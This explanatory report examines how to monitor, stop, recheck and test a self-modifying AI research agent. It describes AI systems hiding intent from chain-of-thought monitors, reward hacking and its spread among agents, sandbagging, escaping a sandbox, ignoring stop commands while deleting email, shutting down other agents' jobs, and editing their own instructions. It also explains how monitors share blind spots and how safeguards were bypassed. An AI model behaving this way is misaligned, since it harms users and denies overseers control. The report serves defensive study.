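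Shared misses do the most damage when the company counts on one monitor to back up another. Suppose both monitors read every action and either can raise an alert. If each independently misses 10% of harmful actions, both miss the same one 1% of the time, and one harmful action gets through every ten days. If they always miss the same cases, one gets through every day. This arrangement would also produce about 25,000 false alarms a day, so it would be practical only for a small set of especially dangerous actions.

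A mistake that neither monitor recognises does more harm when the AI system repeats it. Suppose the day's ten harmful actions are all the same mistake. If the two-stage monitoring system misses each one independently with a probability of 19%, the chance that it misses all ten is $0.19^{10}$, or about six in 100 million. But if neither monitor recognises that mistake, all ten get through, and the company believes there were no harmful actions that day.

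In Anthropic's study of testers, the dangerous commands that the testers missed overlapped with those that auto mode missed. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At their usual rate, the testers would have stopped about 16 of these, but they stopped six. Having a person check the commands auto mode let through would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

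Monitors that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same problems. Auto mode's two steps receive the same text and differ only in their final instruction, so the second step takes little extra computation but has no new evidence. The company could add a simple counter that raises an alert when the agent deletes an unusual number of files. It could also have one monitor check the agent's actions and another check its reasoning.

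### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text can help a monitor distinguish between actions that look identical. For example, the research agent might copy a database to back it up before a risky change or to use the data for something the company has forbidden, and its chain of thought may reveal the purpose.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often openly stated in their chain of thought that they intended to misbehave, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could catch them by reading it. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

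More capable models may become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's warning of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

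OpenAI also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, which may be right. But if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, a model whose reasoning is harder to read would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

Auto mode checks only what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. It excludes everything the agent writes about its own actions, including its chain of thought, so that this text can't sway the decision. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode became worse at spotting overreach when it also read the agent's text and tool outputs. The research agent's reasoning is worth reading while it remains informative, but the company should be able to catch the most damaging actions without it.

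### What the monitor covers

Monitoring cannot catch problems in activity it does not cover. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviewed the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. In October 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring and estimated that only about 75–94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

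OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover all evaluations of its most advanced models, all their reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first check a model's internal activity for patterns. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and actions, investigative agents examine the full transcript, and people handle the cases that need intervention.

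OpenAI tested the extended system on the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it extended the system, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch new kinds of incidents.

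### Whether groups of agents regulate themselves

If the research agent starts other agents, they could in principle watch one another. Sheth and colleagues question the view that groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour on their own, making open-ended systems safer. They argue that coordination in controlled settings is not evidence of reliable self-regulation, and that group dynamics can also amplify failures. Three experiments from late 2026 give much stronger reasons for doubt.

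In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it, and told them not to get round the test and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

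Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. The record contained code that passed the faulty test, and no honest solution passed it.

Vaid also found the best evidence for self-regulation. When the record contained one cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But in a separate experiment where the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

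When one cheater was planted in each network of 256 agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. They also depend on the model. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption of ten harmful actions a day. If a company runs many agents that read each other's work, one accepted cheat could multiply that number. The copies might also resemble one another, and a shared blind spot does the most harm when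 they do.

Agents can also fail to regulate one another because none takes responsibility for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

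The teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety document before dividing the work.

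*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that served different people. In one of its four settings, several researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As the groups grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using OpenAI and Qwen models often shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 agents never did.

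These were mostly failures of coordination rather than rule-breaking, and the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request at once. The remedies also differed between settings. A lead agent improved the division of the computing budget, but letting only the lead check out made almost no difference to group orders and bookings. For those tasks, blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages helped. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs with this block, 73% honoured the request at issue, compared with 46% when they reran them without it.

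Groups of agents can correct one another under some conditions, but a company can't assume they will. If the research agent starts helpers, the company should make one of them responsible for the combined result and keep the outside monitor watching that one too. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before then.

### The email deletion

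Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was the OpenClaw user whose agent deleted her email in February 2026. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger the memory compression, and the agent lost that instruction in the process.

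Willison describes a screenshot of Yue's messages to the agent as she tried to stop it. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting emails. Yue ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes, but by then it had deleted hundreds.

Yue's stop commands were chat messages, so they could work only if the agent obeyed them. Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its memory to get approval before acting, but that rule also works only if the agent obeys it. A dependable stop has to be imposed from outside the agent, by cutting its network connection, cancelling its access tokens and freezing its processes.

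### A stop procedure for the research agent

The research agent takes about 12 actions a second, so three minutes of ignored messages would let it take about 2,100 more. Business Today reports that when one of OpenAI's models reached the internet during training in September 2026, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Even with a response that fast, the research agent would take 12,500 actions in those 18 minutes. Software therefore has to stop the agent first, and people can then decide what happens next.

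Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. The research agent needs a different limit because its two-stage monitor produces about 108 alerts on an ordinary day, so a daily limit of 20 would stop it within five hours. Reaching a limit of 20 alerts in one hour would be a better sign of trouble, since the normal rate is four or five.

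| What happens | Who stops it | How fast | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags one action | The monitor blocks the action | Before it runs | The agent gets the reason and may try another way |
| Three blocks in a row, or 20 in an hour | A control program outside the agent's reach freezes that agent | Within one second | Files and memory stay frozen until a person has read the log |
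| The agent tries to change its limits or logs, or an employee sees something alarming | The control program, or any employee who works with the agent, freezes it and everything it started | Within ten seconds | The control program cancels access tokens and scheduled jobs, holds unsent drafts and saves a copy for investigators |

Employees should be able to stop the agent without a manager's permission. A needless stop wastes some computing time and delays a result, while hesitation could cost the company a large part of the $76,000. Restarting needs more care, so the company could require two people to agree to it, at least one of whom has no stake in the agent's output.

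Stopping a system suddenly can cause damage. The company can safely abandon a search partway through, but stopping the agent while it is changing shared files could leave them unusable. The agent should therefore work on a copy, which replaces the original only when the changes are complete. A laboratory robot would need a safe position to move to, since freezing it while it holds a hot flask could be worse than letting it put the flask down.

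Scheduled jobs and helper agents may keep running after the main agent has stopped, so they need to be stopped too. Before a restart, investigators should remove bad examples from any record that the agents share. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats even when the record marked the cheats as rejected, though Vaid did not test whether removing them works.

Sometimes a company has to stop a whole line of work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. eWeek reports that one large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI introduced stricter safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs stayed paused. The company with the research agent should write its restart conditions in advance, because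 pressure to resume will grow each day the agent is off.

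## Rechecking the system each time it changes itself

Every week, the research agent proposes a new version of its own code. The company has to decide whether to run it but only has test results for the previous version.

An approval can also become outdated while the code stays the same. An agent that is allowed to read a shared folder is safe until someone puts payroll files there. The company therefore has to recheck the agent whenever it changes itself or its rules, tools or data change.

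A weekly update could go like this:

1. A program outside the agent's reach saves the candidate and lists every difference from the running version, including changes to instructions, memory and tools.
2. Testers run the candidate, the running version and a fallback through tests that reflect today's rules.
3. From the versions that pass, the company chooses one to do next week's work.
4. The company decides separately which version the agent will edit next.
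5. If nothing passes, the agent stays off until something does.

Ren and colleagues describe an algorithm from the 1990s that went back through a system's changes to itself and undid some, so that its rewards would keep growing faster over the long run. A company needs the same ability, but it also has to check whether the version it returns to is safe.

### A permission check that went stale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, tested most of these steps in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They built small programs that had to follow exact rules about permission in four tasks. Two of the tasks were to return data only to sessions with current access and to write files only inside an approved folder. The other two covered a simulated user's consent and approvals for using a tool.

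Language models repeatedly rewrote these programs to make them cheaper to run. The models had instructions to keep every rule, and nobody attacked the programs. The test environment kept its own record of each action, so a program could not hide an unauthorised one. Programs also had to complete the permitted work, so one that refused every request failed.

A full permission check used 12 units, while checking whether a permission's version number had changed used one. The obvious way to use fewer units was to store the first result and reuse it until the version number changed. Programs that did this passed every test.

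The researchers then changed the service so that one permission could depend on another. For example, if a manager lends her access to an assistant and the company later withdraws the manager's access, the assistant's access should end too, but the version number on the assistant's permission stays the same. The more efficient programs kept using the stored answer. The original programs remained correct because they asked for the current answer every time.

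Three models produced 72 series of revisions. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission. Programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail at permitted work instead, and those from Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's selected program was correct all 792 times in a separate experiment with fixed rules, but this reliability did not extend to a rule written later.

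### Old scores

Many self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier versions and choose among them by score. The researchers tested what happens to such an archive when the rules change by putting their permission tasks into OpenEvolve, an open-source program-search system, and into parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran 48 histories and introduced the new rule after eight rounds of editing.

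When selection relied on the old scores, an unsafe program stayed in use in 22 of the 48 histories, and the same one was still in use after 100 rounds, although each of those archives also contained a correct program. In one history, the unsafe program dated from round 3 and had a stored score of 0.108, but it scored zero under the new tests. The archive already contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13, and once the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the one from round 13 before writing any new code.

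The researchers compared old and refreshed scores after 60 rounds, with the same amount of editing in each case:

| Programs in use, out of 48 | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

The independent tests combined events in ways that the original ones did not. One of the three remaining failures came from a program that stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old answer for request B look current. Retesting finds only the faults the tests can expose, so the company should keep adding new combinations of events to the tests and hide some of them from the agent.

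Which version gets the fresh test also matters. In the 72 histories, checking only the version that the model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, as many as checking neither version. When the version about to run was checked, the original tests found no unsafe programs running at the end and the independent tests found two. A company with time for only one check should check the version that will run.

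### When every candidate fails

A test can expose an unsafe program without stopping it. If the running version and all the candidates fail the test, some update rules keep the running version because no candidate has beaten it.

Two models proposed repairs for 42 programs that had already failed. All the proposed repairs failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of these 14 cases, while returning to the original program restored it in all of them. The experiment's design guaranteed that returning to the original would work, since that program was correct and the rules had not changed. The result for keeping the current program is more useful to a company, because it means that good tests alone would have left all 14 unsafe programs running.

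A good final version also doesn't prove that the earlier ones were safe. In one set of 66 histories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a correct program every time, but in 39 of them an unsafe program had been in use at some point.

A fallback version can also fail when the rules change. For each of the 72 histories, the researchers found the latest version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rule, 20 of these versions were unsafe and 15 made other mistakes. Reverting to the last version that worked is therefore risky unless someone has tested it against the current rules. In another experiment, a new requirement made every saved program fail, including the original. Pausing prevented unauthorised actions while the models worked on a repair, which took one round in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other.

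Whether a model edits the failed version of a program or starts again from the original affects how quickly the system recovers. After three less capable models had spent six rounds repairing the 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they started from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point, so this choice may matter less as models improve. Even these two models needed a fallback for the rounds before the repair was ready.

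### What the checks cost

The main experiment followed 288 histories under each of several update rules. With full testing from the start, all 288 ended with a correct program, and those programs cost an average of 43% less to run than the originals. A looser update rule, which used fewer tests in the first three rounds and kept the current program when everything failed, saved 61%, but 95 of its 288 final programs broke the rules or failed at permitted work. Some of the extra saving came from switching to unsafe programs. In the consent task, 60 of the 61 switches from a safe program to an unsafe one also made the program cheaper to run.

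These savings don't include the resources used for testing. When each version handled only one batch of routine work, testing used more resources than the improvements saved. At 100 batches per version, the total saving was about 37% with full testing and 35% with a tested rollback. The research agent takes seven million actions between revisions, so it could spread the resources for a thorough test over all of them. For a tool that the agent will use only twice, keeping the old version may take fewer resources than revising and testing it.

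### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment used small programs and exact rules. A session either had permission at a given moment or did not, and the researchers assumed that their tests judged this correctly. No comparable test exists for whether a research summary misleads its readers or whether a new tool would help a criminal. The experiment also started from programs known to be correct. A company may have no such version of its agent, in which case its safest fallback is to switch the agent off.

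The models that did the editing never changed. An agent that retrains its own weights is harder to recheck, because a reviewer can't read a change in weights as a list of altered lines, and the change may affect any task. The permission programs also had no way to recognise a test. A language model might behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so a pass would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in actual use.

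Self-improvement did not always make matters worse. The researchers also let models revise the instructions and stored history of customer-service agents for airlines and shops, then checked whether the agents would still propose an action after the customer had withdrawn permission. Under the update rule that built on the latest version, the agents did so in 16 of 168 cases at the start and 14 of 168 after six rounds, so the revisions did not measurably increase a problem the agents already had.

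### Precautions in self-modifying research systems

In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues ran agent-written code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing. They kept the final test tasks away from the agents. They also used fixed procedures for scoring agents and choosing which ones to build on, partly for safety.

The researchers seem to have lost little by keeping the selection procedure fixed. In a side experiment, they let agents rewrite it, starting from random selection. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for purely random selection and 0.532 for the procedure the researchers had designed by hand. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give a company no reason to let an agent choose among its own versions.

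Liu and colleagues took similar precautions with the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose containers had no network access and could read the host computer's files but not change them. They warn that a bad self-edit can persist in later versions, and that an agent with access to production systems could spread changes that are hard to audit or reverse. They call for a fresh safety review before anyone gives such an agent wider access. They did no dedicated safety audit of the agents their system produced, so the improved coding scores are not evidence that those agents were safe to use elsewhere.

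Hyperagents warns that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled tests may become strained or unworkable as the systems grow more capable. Current research systems are not always that fast. One Mendel Gödel Machine run made 24 attempts to modify an agent in about 40 hours, or one every 100 minutes. At that rate, a person could read most changes made during the day, but could not cover the night or keep up with 50 runs at once.

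The company controls how often the agent revises itself. With one revision a week, a reviewer has days to read the changes and ask what they are for. Before allowing hourly revisions, the company should reduce the agent's access, because it will then have to rely almost entirely on automated tests.

### The altered instruction file

Sheth and colleagues cite an unconfirmed account of an OpenClaw agent that added to its own instructions, in a file called SOUL.md. The additions skipped every check and reportedly went unnoticed for two weeks.

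OpenClaw's design makes such an incident possible. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent can edit the plain-text files that shape its behaviour, and OpenClaw automatically loads SOUL.md into the model's prompt. There is no separate step for putting a new version into use, so a line the agent adds at night can affect its work the next morning, with no natural point in between for a test.

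Users may even welcome these edits. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes finding a "strategic decision filter" in the files that an OpenClaw agent had been updating by itself. The user had never dictated the filter but agreed with it. OpenClaw's registry also offers an add-on for agents that keep changing themselves. The registry's automated review (ClawHub, *Openclaw Soul*, 2026) warns that the add-on makes lasting changes to an agent's behaviour, memory and permissions, and advises people to install it only if they want those changes.

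A better-documented case had a similar gap in its records. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. It then published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected the code, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). The operator later admitted not knowing which model had added or changed some lines in the agent's configuration, including "Don't stand down". The operator could only guess that some of the drift began after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It is unclear whether those lines caused the attack, and it is hard to find out without a history of the file.

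These single cases don't show how often agents drift. *Agents of Chaos* notes that there is little evidence about how agents fail in practice when they run continuously and can modify their own state. But the protection takes little effort, because a program outside the agent's reach can compare the instruction files with the approved copies every few minutes and freeze the agent if they differ. The research agent could still propose new instructions, but they would go through the same weekly update as its code.

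### Tracing a fault

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know which version was running, what it did and where the faulty part came from. Hyperagents published logs of every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and test result. A company should also record the exact model and the rules in force at the time, since a change in the rules alone can make a program unsafe.

The log has to include everything an agent read before it made an edit, as well as a list of its parent versions. One of the Mendel Gödel Machine's methods gives an agent the record of an agent from another branch and prompts it to adopt whatever worked there. A mistake could spread between branches in the same way.

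Investigators can study a fault by saving each version of the system and replaying the same inputs through it. They usually can't recreate the fault by running the whole process again, because language models can give different answers to the same request and companies update the models behind their services. Sheth and colleagues add that an open-ended system's earlier surroundings and internal states are hard to rebuild.

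Zhang and colleagues used a replay of this kind to explain a failure in the consent task. A user agreed to an action and later withdrew consent. The program received two requests before the withdrawal and two after it. The failed version carried out all four, while the repaired version refused the last two. The repair included a new condition that compared the date-like number on the stored consent with the current one. Without the saved requests and both versions of the program, investigators would have known that it broke the rules but might not have found the missing comparison.

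Saved versions also speed up the search. Suppose the research agent develops a fault by week 30, and the company has kept all 30 weekly versions. Investigators can test the week 15 version first to see whether the fault began by then or later. By halving the range each time, they can find where the fault began in about five tests.

This shortcut assumes that the fault stayed once it appeared, which is not always true. One of the permission histories had a correct program at round 20, an unsafe one at round 63, a correct one at round 68 and another unsafe one at round 93. The two failures came from different revisions. A search by halving could find the failure at round 93 and miss the one at round 63. If the fault might have harmed someone, investigators should therefore test every version that ran.

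The agent's own notes can give investigators a place to start. One hyperagent built itself a memory and recorded that its accuracy at predicting which papers a conference would accept had fallen from 61% to 52%. It attributed the drop to an overcorrection in the previous revision, which left it accepting 94% of the papers. But the agent can rewrite its notes as easily as its code, so investigators should check them against a log that it can't edit.

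## Testing whether the guardrails and monitors work

The company with the research agent now has limits, monitors and a weekly check of each new version, but it doesn't know how well any of them works. Suppose its testers attack the sandbox for a week and fail to get anything out of it. The sandbox may be strong, or the testers may have lacked the time, skill or computing power to break it.

### Choosing the claim

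OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks testers to state which of three claims a result supports: what a system can do, how well a safeguard holds, or how systems compare. Testing what a system can do takes elicitation, the effort to draw out its strongest performance. Each claim needs its own harness, its own budget of attempts, time and computing, and its own report. For the research agent, the tests could look like this:

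| Claim | Harness | Budget | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can find a way into the payroll system | The strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly build | What such a user would spend | The setup, the cost, and why it resembles real use |
| The monitor stops attempts to send out customer records | An attack setup built for the most capable attacker the company expects | That attacker's resources | The monitor's settings, the attack method and the effort |
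| Version 12 is safer than version 11 | The same for both, chosen in advance | The same for both | The shared tasks, the scoring and the known limits |

A company makes a mistake if it runs one of these tests and reports the result as if it had run another. If versions 11 and 12 both fail to reach the payroll system in the same simple harness, the company has learned that neither did better in that harness, but version 12 might still be able to get in under other conditions.

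The harness alone can determine the result of a capability test. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness condensed its working memory while keeping the important details, so testers who left this feature out would have underestimated the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a bigger improvement. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, but in a new harness the same model exploited 71% with one attempt and all of them with several.

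Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because nobody can tell whether a better harness exists. This is another reason to rely on access limits, though the company still has to test whether the agent can break them.

Scores are comparable only if the test harness stays the same. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models to keep their scores comparable.

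### How many clean runs are enough

Let $p$ be the chance that a safeguard fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest $p$ they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

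For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, 300 test runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Suppose the company wants to show that the research agent leaks data in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, and needs 30,000 test tasks to do it. If each takes five minutes, the full test takes 2,500 hours. Fifteen copies of the agent running continuously would finish in about a week, but the next revision would arrive just then and testing would have to start over. To finish in a day, the company would need about 105 copies.

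The company could count old runs towards the new version only if it had other reason to believe the revision can't affect leaks. A reviewer might establish this for a change to a chart's colours, but the company should start testing again after a change to how the agent handles files.

Requiring zero leaks can also reject good versions. A version that leaks once in 100,000 runs has a tenth of the target rate, but it has about a 26% chance of leaking at least once in 30,000 runs. If the company allows one leak, it needs about 47,000 runs for the same confidence. If its graders recognise only 80% of leaks, it needs 37,500 runs with no detected leak instead of 30,000.

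Less demanding claims are much easier to test. To show that a monitor catches at least 90% of harmful actions, testers could plant 29 different ones and check that it flags them all. A monitor that caught only 90% would pass this test with probability $0.9^{29}$, or just under 5%. Testers would also need to run the monitor on harmless actions, because even a small false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than people can review.

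### Related runs and attackers

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, given the failure rate. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios, run each 100 times and see no leaks. If a leak depends mostly on the scenario, the 30,000 runs amount to about 300 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 1% of scenarios, a hundred times weaker than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent runs would give.

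Attackers violate the assumption more thoroughly because they learn from failures and repeat successes. If each attempt costs $20 and a random attempt works once in 10,000 tries, the first success would cost an attacker about $200,000 on average. After that, the same method might work every time for $20.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a method of this kind when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts discovered a single pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used a coding agent to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn, even after a block. Testing with ordinary prompts, even thirty thousand of them, would have been a poor substitute for this expert testing.

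A failure rate is the right measure for accidents in ordinary work. For attacks, the company should report how skilled the attackers were, what they spent and how far they got. Firewalls and file permissions need a different kind of test. A rule that blocks a connection once will block the same connection every time, so testers learn more by trying every route once than by trying one route repeatedly.

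### What distorts a score

Models often get credit for tasks they haven't done, a problem called reward hacking. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.4's estimate was about 13 hours until people reviewed its successes and found that some came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate was about six hours, according to OpenAI's playbook.

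METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

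There's no neutral way to score a model's attempts to cheat on a test. Counting them as failures is fair when testing whether the model can do honest work, but in a test of whether it is dangerous, this can make it look safer than it is, because finding a hole in the test software is itself a hacking skill.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their chains of thought often didn't mention it. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore used another model to read the full record of each attempt at a task. It reduced this monitor's false alarms over several rounds, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had already found to see how many it missed.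 AISI still treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

Too small a token budget can make a test understate what a model can do. OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI hacking exercise in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An attacker with a larger budget might therefore get more from the model than the test showed. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI limited tasks in a different series to 2.5 million tokens to make models easier to compare, and acknowledged that this understates what they can do.

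Refusals can hide a model's abilities. The biology evaluator SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35–90% of the questions in two of its tests but did better than other models on the ones they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its score is 32% if refusals count as wrong answers and 80% if they are left out. The second figure is closer to what someone could get from the model after breaking its safeguards, though it may still mislead if the model refused the hardest questions. Testers can avoid the problem by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. METR tested such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the one meant for release.

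Contamination means that the model has seen the answers or can look them up. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes cases where an agent finds information during a test that it wouldn't have in the real situation. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The research agent's own memory is another source of contamination. If it keeps notes on one test, its score on the next may reflect those notes. The testers should wipe the test copy's memory of earlier tests or write new tasks.

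Broken tasks can give misleading results. A capable model may fail because a file is missing, or a weak one may pass because someone left an answer key in a folder. Impossible tasks can also provoke behaviour that nobody meant to test. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that it had no solution, and the model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. Testers should therefore solve each task themselves, or have a reference program solve it, before giving it to the agent.

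### When the model suspects a test

An agent could also behave well because it thinks someone is testing it. This evaluation awareness can make a dangerous model look safe. It can also make a capable model look weak if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by letting it learn that high scores might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% when Apollo removed the incentive to underperform. We can't tell from the scores whether GPT-5.5 has no tendency to sandbag or answered honestly because it recognised a test of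 honesty.

AISI warned in December that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026).

Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour, so testers need not throw away all 96% of runs. Anthropic's own audit, which used tools that read the model's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. The model might have behaved better than usual, or taken more risks because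 it thought nothing was real.

If a model mentions tests less often in its written reasoning, that isn't necessarily progress. Forkast reports that Apollo said of GPT-5.6 Sol that lower awareness in the written reasoning could mean either that the model was less aware of being tested or that testers could see less of its awareness. METR was somewhat reassured by the same model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved openly far less.

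The company can measure how much recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour by running the same tasks with and without clues that they are a test. If the research agent skips a required check in, say, 1% of the obvious tests and 4% of the realistic ones, the company should distrust every good result from an obvious test. Matching rates are reassuring, but the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

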